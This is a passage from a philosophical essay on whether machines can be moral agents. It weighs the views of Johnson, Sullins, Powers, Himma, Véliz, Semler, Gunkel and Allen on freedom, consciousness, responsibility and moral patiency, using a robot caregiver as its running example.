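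She could also rely on the fact that computers will always be the direct or indirect products of human decisions. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a similar argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that engineering and programming undermine a robot's autonomy and so disqualify it as a moral agent. This would justify the word "never", but she would have to explain why a person whose parents selected every gene is not disqualified as well.

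The other way forward is to say what freedom requires. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes three conditions: the system is an intentional agent, it has alternative courses of action, and its intentional states make the difference to what it does. Like Johnson, he insists on real alternatives, but he looks for them at the level where we describe agents and their choices, so the underlying algorithm can be deterministic. He points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the criminal could break the laws of nature. He argues that we should credit a machine with free will if we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that chooses and controls its actions.

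List does not try to settle whether any current system qualifies, though he notes that Martela (2025) used the same three conditions to argue that agents built on large language models have "functional free will". Johnson could reply that List's standard is too weak, but she would then need to propose a stronger one and give some reason to believe that human beings meet it.

### Arkin's complaint

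Johnson also has a practical reason for her view. She thinks attributing independent agency to computers is dangerous because it disconnects what they do from the people who create and deploy them. It encourages the belief that technology develops by a logic of its own, which discourages people from trying to change its direction.

Ronald Arkin raised a similar worry in a 2007 technical report on military robots, writing that Sullins's position "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". Arkin was designing a system to keep a robot's use of lethal force within ethical limits, which he described as the beginnings of "an ethical robotic warfighter" (reprinted in Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). When such a machine kills the wrong person, it matters a great deal that somebody is clearly responsible.

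Sullins answers that machines we recognise as our moral equals are some way off, but that we must be ready to give them that status. He expects less capable machines to cause "vexing problems" long before then. He treats these machines like guard dogs, giving most of the praise or blame to their owners and operators.

Sullins accepts that his view complicates matters but thinks the complication is necessary. That is a fair answer, because if a robot were a moral agent, an account of responsibility that left it out would be simpler but wrong. But his treatment of less capable machines is harder to defend. If owners and operators get most of the blame, he needs to say who gets the rest. It could go to the programmers, but if any of it goes to the robot, a commander could excuse himself by partly blaming the robot, while a guard dog's owner could not do the same with the dog.

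*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), which Johnson wrote with Merel Noorman, rejects that excuse. If people release machines for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it will be because they decided to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about calling robots moral agents, but it doesn't settle whether any robot could be one.

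### Powers on reasons of the machine's own

Thomas Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, discusses Sullins and Johnson as opposing sides of one debate. He had worked with Johnson, and her five conditions come from an unpublished manuscript they wrote together. He still holds that a moral agent must act on internal states that are its own reasons, but he now thinks a computer could in principle do so. He therefore agrees with Johnson that it is not enough for observers to find talk of intentions useful, and he agrees with Sullins that machines can be moral agents.

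Powers's example is a computer that kills a man called Jones. It contains a representation of where Jones is standing, another that Jones is to be killed, and a command to use lethal force against him. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused the killing in the normal running of the software, but not if an electrical surge flipped the wrong switches. He answers the objection that nobody can find a reason among a computer's circuits by saying that the same is true of a person's neurons, and that reasons belong to a different level of explanation in both cases.

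But a guided missile also contains a target's position and a command to strike, and those seem to express the intentions of the people who launched it. Powers needs to say what would make such states the machine's own. He says he can think of no evidence that could show they are not meaningful to the computer, but that is not evidence that they are. The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Powers cites, has a stricter standard, under which a system's intentionality is original only if the system can think about such things as its own thoughts, the difference between truth and error, or norms and values. The missile would fail that test, though a more sophisticated machine might pass it.

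Powers ends by comparing computers with children. Parents supply a child's genes and much of its early instruction, yet the child comes to have reasons of its own. He expects that future computers will always depend on their blueprint but will not be entirely determined by it. The comparison explains how something can acquire its own intentions from materials that others provided. That makes it a better reply to Johnson's point that all of a computer's intentionality comes from people than Sullins's, which used upbringing to argue that humans may be no freer than robots. Powers does not address Johnson's demand for a special kind of freedom.

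Powers's conclusion supports Sullins less than it may seem to. Powers does not require computers to be conscious to be moral agents, but he thinks that even if they become agents, they are unlikely to be moral patients on any of the main moral theories. On his account, a robot could therefore do wrong without having any of the rights Sullins would give it.

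## Himma's objection from consciousness, and Gunkel's doubts about the question

Powers thinks a computer could be a moral agent without being conscious. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), Kenneth Himma argues that the capacities we require of a moral agent presuppose phenomenal consciousness, or inner subjective experience such as feeling pain. He concludes that machines can be moral agents only if they can be conscious. According to Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Himma thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and similar enough to a human being.

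### From accountability to consciousness

Himma defines a moral agent as one that is accountable for what it does, meaning that moral standards apply to its behaviour and others can appropriately praise or censure it. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, he therefore holds that only something open to blame can be accountable.

Himma thinks accountability requires two capacities. The first is free choice, which requires at least that an agent be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B helplessly angry, B has not freely chosen what B does next. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it. It must also notice which facts make a principle relevant, and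 apply the principle correctly to plain cases, for example by working out that the rule about murder forbids setting fire to a person.

Himma admits that his descriptions of the two capacities do not explicitly mention consciousness, but he finds it reasonable to think that both capacities presuppose it. Jen Semler, who defends the opposite view in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), takes him to claim that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. His descriptions do little to support this claim. Directly causing one's own behaviour is close to Sullins's engineering autonomy, and a robot caregiver could do it. A program could also pick out the relevant facts and sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones without feeling anything. Himma has to say that the program would not understand what it was sorting. He may be right, but he then needs an account of understanding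 that goes beyond the four abilities.

His other argument, which does not depend on understanding, is that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. A manager who reprimands a nurse for leaving a resident lying on the floor for an hour expects her to feel ashamed. Reprimanding the robot caregiver for the same thing might improve its behaviour, if it learns from what people tell it, but retraining it would do just as well.

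This is more convincing, but it concerns whether blaming the robot has any point. It shows that the robot did no wrong only if moral agents must be open to blame, as Himma's definition requires. (Behdadi and Munthe list him among those who think consciousness may be necessary for moral responsibility but not for moral agency, which is hard to reconcile with that definition.) Floridi and Sanders can reject the definition and still agree that nobody should scold the robot. Sullins has more difficulty replying. His third test is about the duties of a role, but he also wants full moral agents to have responsibilities equivalent to those of capable human adults. The robot's responsibilities are not equivalent if it makes no sense to blame it for neglecting them.

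### What nobody can prove

Himma does not argue against Sullins by name, but Sullins had already considered a similar view from Bernhard Irrgang. Irrgang held that a morally responsible act needs a participant with "personality or subjectivity", which he thought no robot could have unless it was a cyborg. Sullins promises to show that this requirement is too restrictive, but later he says only that a robot may have no claim to consciousness. The closest he comes to an argument is his remark that nobody can prove intentionality in humans either.

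Nobody can directly observe a nurse's consciousness or her intentions, but moral agency may still require both. Similarly, a promise is sincere only if the speaker means to keep it, even when nobody can tell whether she does.

According to Behdadi and Munthe, Johansson accepts that moral agents need beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness. Since it is hard to prove that something has these states, she proposes that we treat it as if it had them when it shows the observable features we usually take as signs of them. Sullins could adopt this position and keep his practical conclusion that people should treat the robot caregiver as a moral agent. But he would have to give up the claim that consciousness is irrelevant, and the robot's status would depend on how reliable the signs are.

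Outward signs of feeling are less reliable in robots than in people. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, concedes that she cannot prove algorithms feel nothing, but points out that she cannot prove it about rocks either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says algorithms are sentient. When a nurse winces, we have good reason to think she is in pain, because she has a body like ours. If a robot winces because someone designed it to look hurt, we can explain the wince without supposing that the robot feels anything. Véliz allows that caution may be appropriate if machines become very similar to us, which she thinks would probably require similar bodies.

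### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, betray their friends and insult strangers just as people do, but never feel guilt or compassion. They have a moral impact, as hurricanes do, but she argues that they would not be moral agents because they lack sentience, which for her means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She argues that algorithms are not moral agents for the same reason.

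Véliz holds that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, that only a being that values things can do so, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. At most, an algorithm's "values" are items on a weighted list. She imagines a robot that sees someone carrying a heavy load and offers to take it. The robot does what a kind person would do, but she denies that the carrier's struggle is a reason for the robot to do it. She adds that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. People now often change a language model's answer by arguing with it, so she would have to say that the model is not responding to the reasons *as* reasons.

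Véliz claims that nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, which leaves no room for functional morality, the middle stage on Wallach and Allen's scale. Her moral zombies behave exactly as we do, so she must mean that an unfeeling machine would do the right thing without a moral reason of its own, not that it would behave worse.

Véliz also says that we need experience of pain to understand what inflicting it means. This seems too strong. People born without the ability to feel physical pain can understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. They have suffered in other ways, so she could say instead that a moral agent must have felt *something* bad. But some wrongs, such as secretly rigging an election, need not cause anyone pain, and it is not obvious that understanding them draws on memories of suffering. Her claim about valuing is harder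 to dismiss, because it would be strange to say that a machine valued honesty if nothing had ever mattered to it.

### Semler's unconscious robot

Semler imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who set out to build a moral agent. They can give their robot any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that they could succeed, because moral agency requires action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, and all four are possible without phenomenal consciousness.

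Semler accepts much of Himma's argument. She defines a moral agent as something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible, so she keeps the responsibility requirement that Floridi and Sanders drop. But she denies Himma's premise that the capacities needed for moral agency presuppose phenomenal consciousness. She also has to deny that only conscious beings can be accountable, since her robot can be morally responsible even though it never feels pride or shame.

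She does require access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of a system is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. Antonio Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, describes a simulation that shows how this kind of consciousness might matter to responsibility. In it, Bello and Bridewell's software, which has a mechanism for focusing attention, drives a car that hits a pedestrian. In one version, the software is attending to the middle of the road when the pedestrian comes in from the left. In another, the pedestrian catches its attention and it steers straight at him. Bello and Bridewell say the software can be responsible only in the second version, and they can draw this distinction without asking whether it feels anything.

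Semler argues that if beliefs, desires and intentions can cause actions without being felt, an unconscious robot could act intentionally. Semler supports this with examples of ordinary mental states. In one, Kaitlyn acts on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. In another, Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.

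However, Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people. Some of a conscious person's beliefs may be unfelt even if a being with no feelings at all could not have beliefs, just as some banknotes can be forged although not all of them could be. Semler also argues that none of the most popular theories of belief requires feeling. According to some, a belief is an internal representation. According to others, it is a state with the right causes and effects, or having beliefs consists of behaving in suitable patterns. Himma would need to explain what these theories leave out.

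Moral concepts are more difficult. Semler requires more than using the right words. An agent that can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" should also be able to think "cats are cute", and a moral agent should be able to tell moral norms from mere conventions. She points out that some concepts needed for morality, such as equality and democracy, have no obvious connection with feeling. But she also lists pain among the concepts used in moral reasoning, and on pain Véliz has a better case. A robot could learn what causes pain, how people react to it and why they avoid it. Someone who thinks this is not enough to understand why pain is bad will not accept Semler's robot as a moral agent.

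Semler helps Sullins less than her title suggests. She calls his criteria, like Floridi and Sanders's, "highly revisionary", and wants to show that a machine without consciousness could meet stricter ones. Her robot must actually have beliefs and moral understanding, whereas Sullins's only has to appear to have beliefs. The difference disappears if having beliefs just means behaving in suitable patterns, because any beliefs that observers had to ascribe to the robot would then be real. Sullins would do better to defend that theory of belief than to say that the beliefs need not be real.

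### Practical wisdom in machines

Sullins's later work is about "artificial phronesis". Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the skill of finding the right thing to do in a particular situation. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins explains that people cannot deduce the right action from a rule, and that past experience is never quite enough either, because important situations do not repeat exactly. He thinks robots cannot have meaningful relations with people if they cannot acquire this skill. He looks for a solution in John Dewey, who tried to explain practical wisdom as a natural capacity. If it is one, other kinds of agent might be able to have it too. Groff and Symons (2023) use Aristotle to look for the limits of artificial wisdom, because they think his idea of full moral virtue is hard to treat in a straightforwardly algorithmic way.

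In *Artificial Phronēsis* (2020), Sullins says that machines need a "functional equivalent" of practical wisdom to be moral agents on a par with humans. He takes no position on whether they will ever have it. This does not bring him closer to Himma, since a functional equivalent need not involve any feelings. But he warns that machines may only simulate ethical judgement for some time, and that there is a constant danger of building something that merely seems ethical. In 2006 he was satisfied with beliefs that were "merely apparent", but now he needs a way to tell wisdom from an imitation of it. The most likely candidate is his requirement that the machine act ethically in new situations that call for creative solutions. A machine that had seemed wise for years in familiar situations could presumably still fail that test.

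Sullins returns to consciousness in his work on robots that reason aloud. In *Competent Ethical Reasoning in Robots* (2023), he notes that inner speech helps people become conscious of the important parts of a problem, and says that robots with an inner dialogue have displayed "more conscious and trustworthy actions". In *Ethical Implications of Robot Inner Speech* (2023), he explains that the dialogue is an extra process, added mainly for the user's benefit and not to help the machine reason, so he does not seem to have changed his mind.

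In *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications* (2024), Chella, Pipitone and Sullins propose that people and robots working together will behave more ethically if the robot shares its reasoning. In experiments that Chella describes, a person and a robot set a dining table in a nursing home where some residents have dementia. Preliminary results suggest that hearing the robot's inner speech makes the person more aware of issues affecting those residents. Since it is the person who becomes more aware, the experiments do not suggest that Sullins now requires robots to have experiences.

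### Behdadi and Munthe's practical question

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop arguing about the conditions for artificial moral agency. In their view, the debate is conceptually confused and gives little guidance to people who have to make decisions about machines. They propose asking instead how far machines should be included in practices where we normally assume the participants are moral agents, such as holding someone responsible.

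A care home could use this approach to decide whether its robot may give out medicine unsupervised, and whether to record a missed dose as misconduct or as an equipment fault, without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. Other decisions would revive the dispute over consciousness. Suppose the family of the resident who was left on the floor wants an apology. If the manager thinks an apology from the robot would be worthless because it cannot feel sorry, she is relying on something very like Himma's point about shame.

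Véliz objects that people have practical reasons for asking whether machines are moral agents. If they are not, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do. If they are, we should presumably sue them when they break the law and recognise their rights. She is right that the answer matters, but we don't need a complete theory of moral agency to decide that a machine's owner should pay for the harm it does.

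### Gunkel and the line around the moral community

David Gunkel goes further in *The Machine Question* (2012). He examines how philosophers decide who or what belongs to the moral community, and argues that trying to draw such a line is itself a mistake. The first chapter covers moral agency and the second moral patiency (being owed moral consideration). In the third, he tries to think about ethics without dividing the world into agents and patients.

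Gunkel considers consciousness a poor test. Mark Coeckelbergh (2012) explains in a review of the book that Gunkel finds the concept itself problematic and also objects to the "leap" from what we can observe to a conclusion, positive or negative, about what is going on inside. On this view, Véliz is no more entitled to say that a robot feels nothing than its owner is to say that it is sad. Sullins avoids the leap by requiring only that the robot's beliefs be apparent. But Gunkel treats all inferences of this kind alike, although some are much better than others. We know a good deal about why nurses and robots wince, and that gives us better grounds for inferring pain in a nurse than in a robot.

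Coeckelbergh objects instead that Gunkel relies on the problem of how we can know other minds, which comes from Descartes, while trying to get away from Descartes's way of thinking.

Gunkel mainly criticizes the literature for discussing whether machines can be moral agents separately from whether they can be moral patients. He accuses Wallach and Allen of an "investigative bait and switch", because they raise the question of machines' moral status and then back away from it. He also calls the idea of an agent that is not a patient "unrealistic".

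Gunkel thinks that every criterion for membership in the moral community leaves something out, so he does not propose to solve the problem by admitting machines. He argues that philosophers have used "machine" as the name for whatever they exclude. Descartes, for example, excluded animals by describing them as machines. Gunkel turns to the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom an encounter with another being makes an ethical demand on us before we have worked out what that being is. Against Levinas, Gunkel suggests that animals and even machines might make such a demand. He concludes that the machine "institutes a kind of fundamental and irresolvable questioning", and that any ethical guidelines we adopt are provisional.

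If encounters come first, the people who live with the robot caregiver should not wait for the results of Sullins's three tests before asking how to treat it. But Gunkel gives them little help in answering. Coeckelbergh complains that Gunkel never really explains what it would mean for a machine to have what Levinas calls a "face". Gunkel also criticises human beings for setting the rules of membership in the moral community themselves, but then writes that "we, and we alone" are responsible for deciding who belongs to it. Johnson and Miller also leave the status of computers to human decision, but they give a reason for deciding one way.

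### Allen's reply, and the robot's interests

In a review of *The Machine Question*, Colin Allen defends the book he wrote with Wallach. He says current machines cannot suffer but can still behave in ways that matter ethically, so engineers need to control that behaviour. He thinks nothing important follows if someone refuses to call this artificial moral agency. He complains that Gunkel ignores roboticists such as Ronald Arkin, whose dispute with Noel Sharkey is about what battlefield robots can do, including whether they can tell combatants from civilians. But he grants that Gunkel connects robot ethics to a much broader ethical discussion.

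Allen also denies that agents must be patients, noting that a good surgeon may never have had an operation and a good literary agent may be unable to write a good book. The literary agent is the better example, because the surgeon could still have an operation, whereas the machines in question cannot be patients at all. In any case, Allen is right that Gunkel needs a specific reason why nothing could be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

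Véliz's argument gives a reason to think that every moral agent is also a moral patient, though she sets aside the question of what we owe to algorithms. If a moral agent must be able to feel pleasure and pain, then others can hurt it. If Semler is right that a moral agent need not feel anything, this reason no longer holds. A robot could then do wrong even though nobody could hurt it, which is close to what Powers expects of computers.

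Neither Allen nor Coeckelbergh mentions Sullins. Gunkel's charge of neglecting patiency does not fit Sullins well, because he says explicitly that a robot that passes his tests has rights. He imagines a future caregiver that has to balance "the interests of the machine and the patient equitably". The patient wants to be comfortable, to be free of pain and to have some say in when she takes her tablets, but Sullins does not say what the machine's interests are, or how it could have any if it feels nothing.
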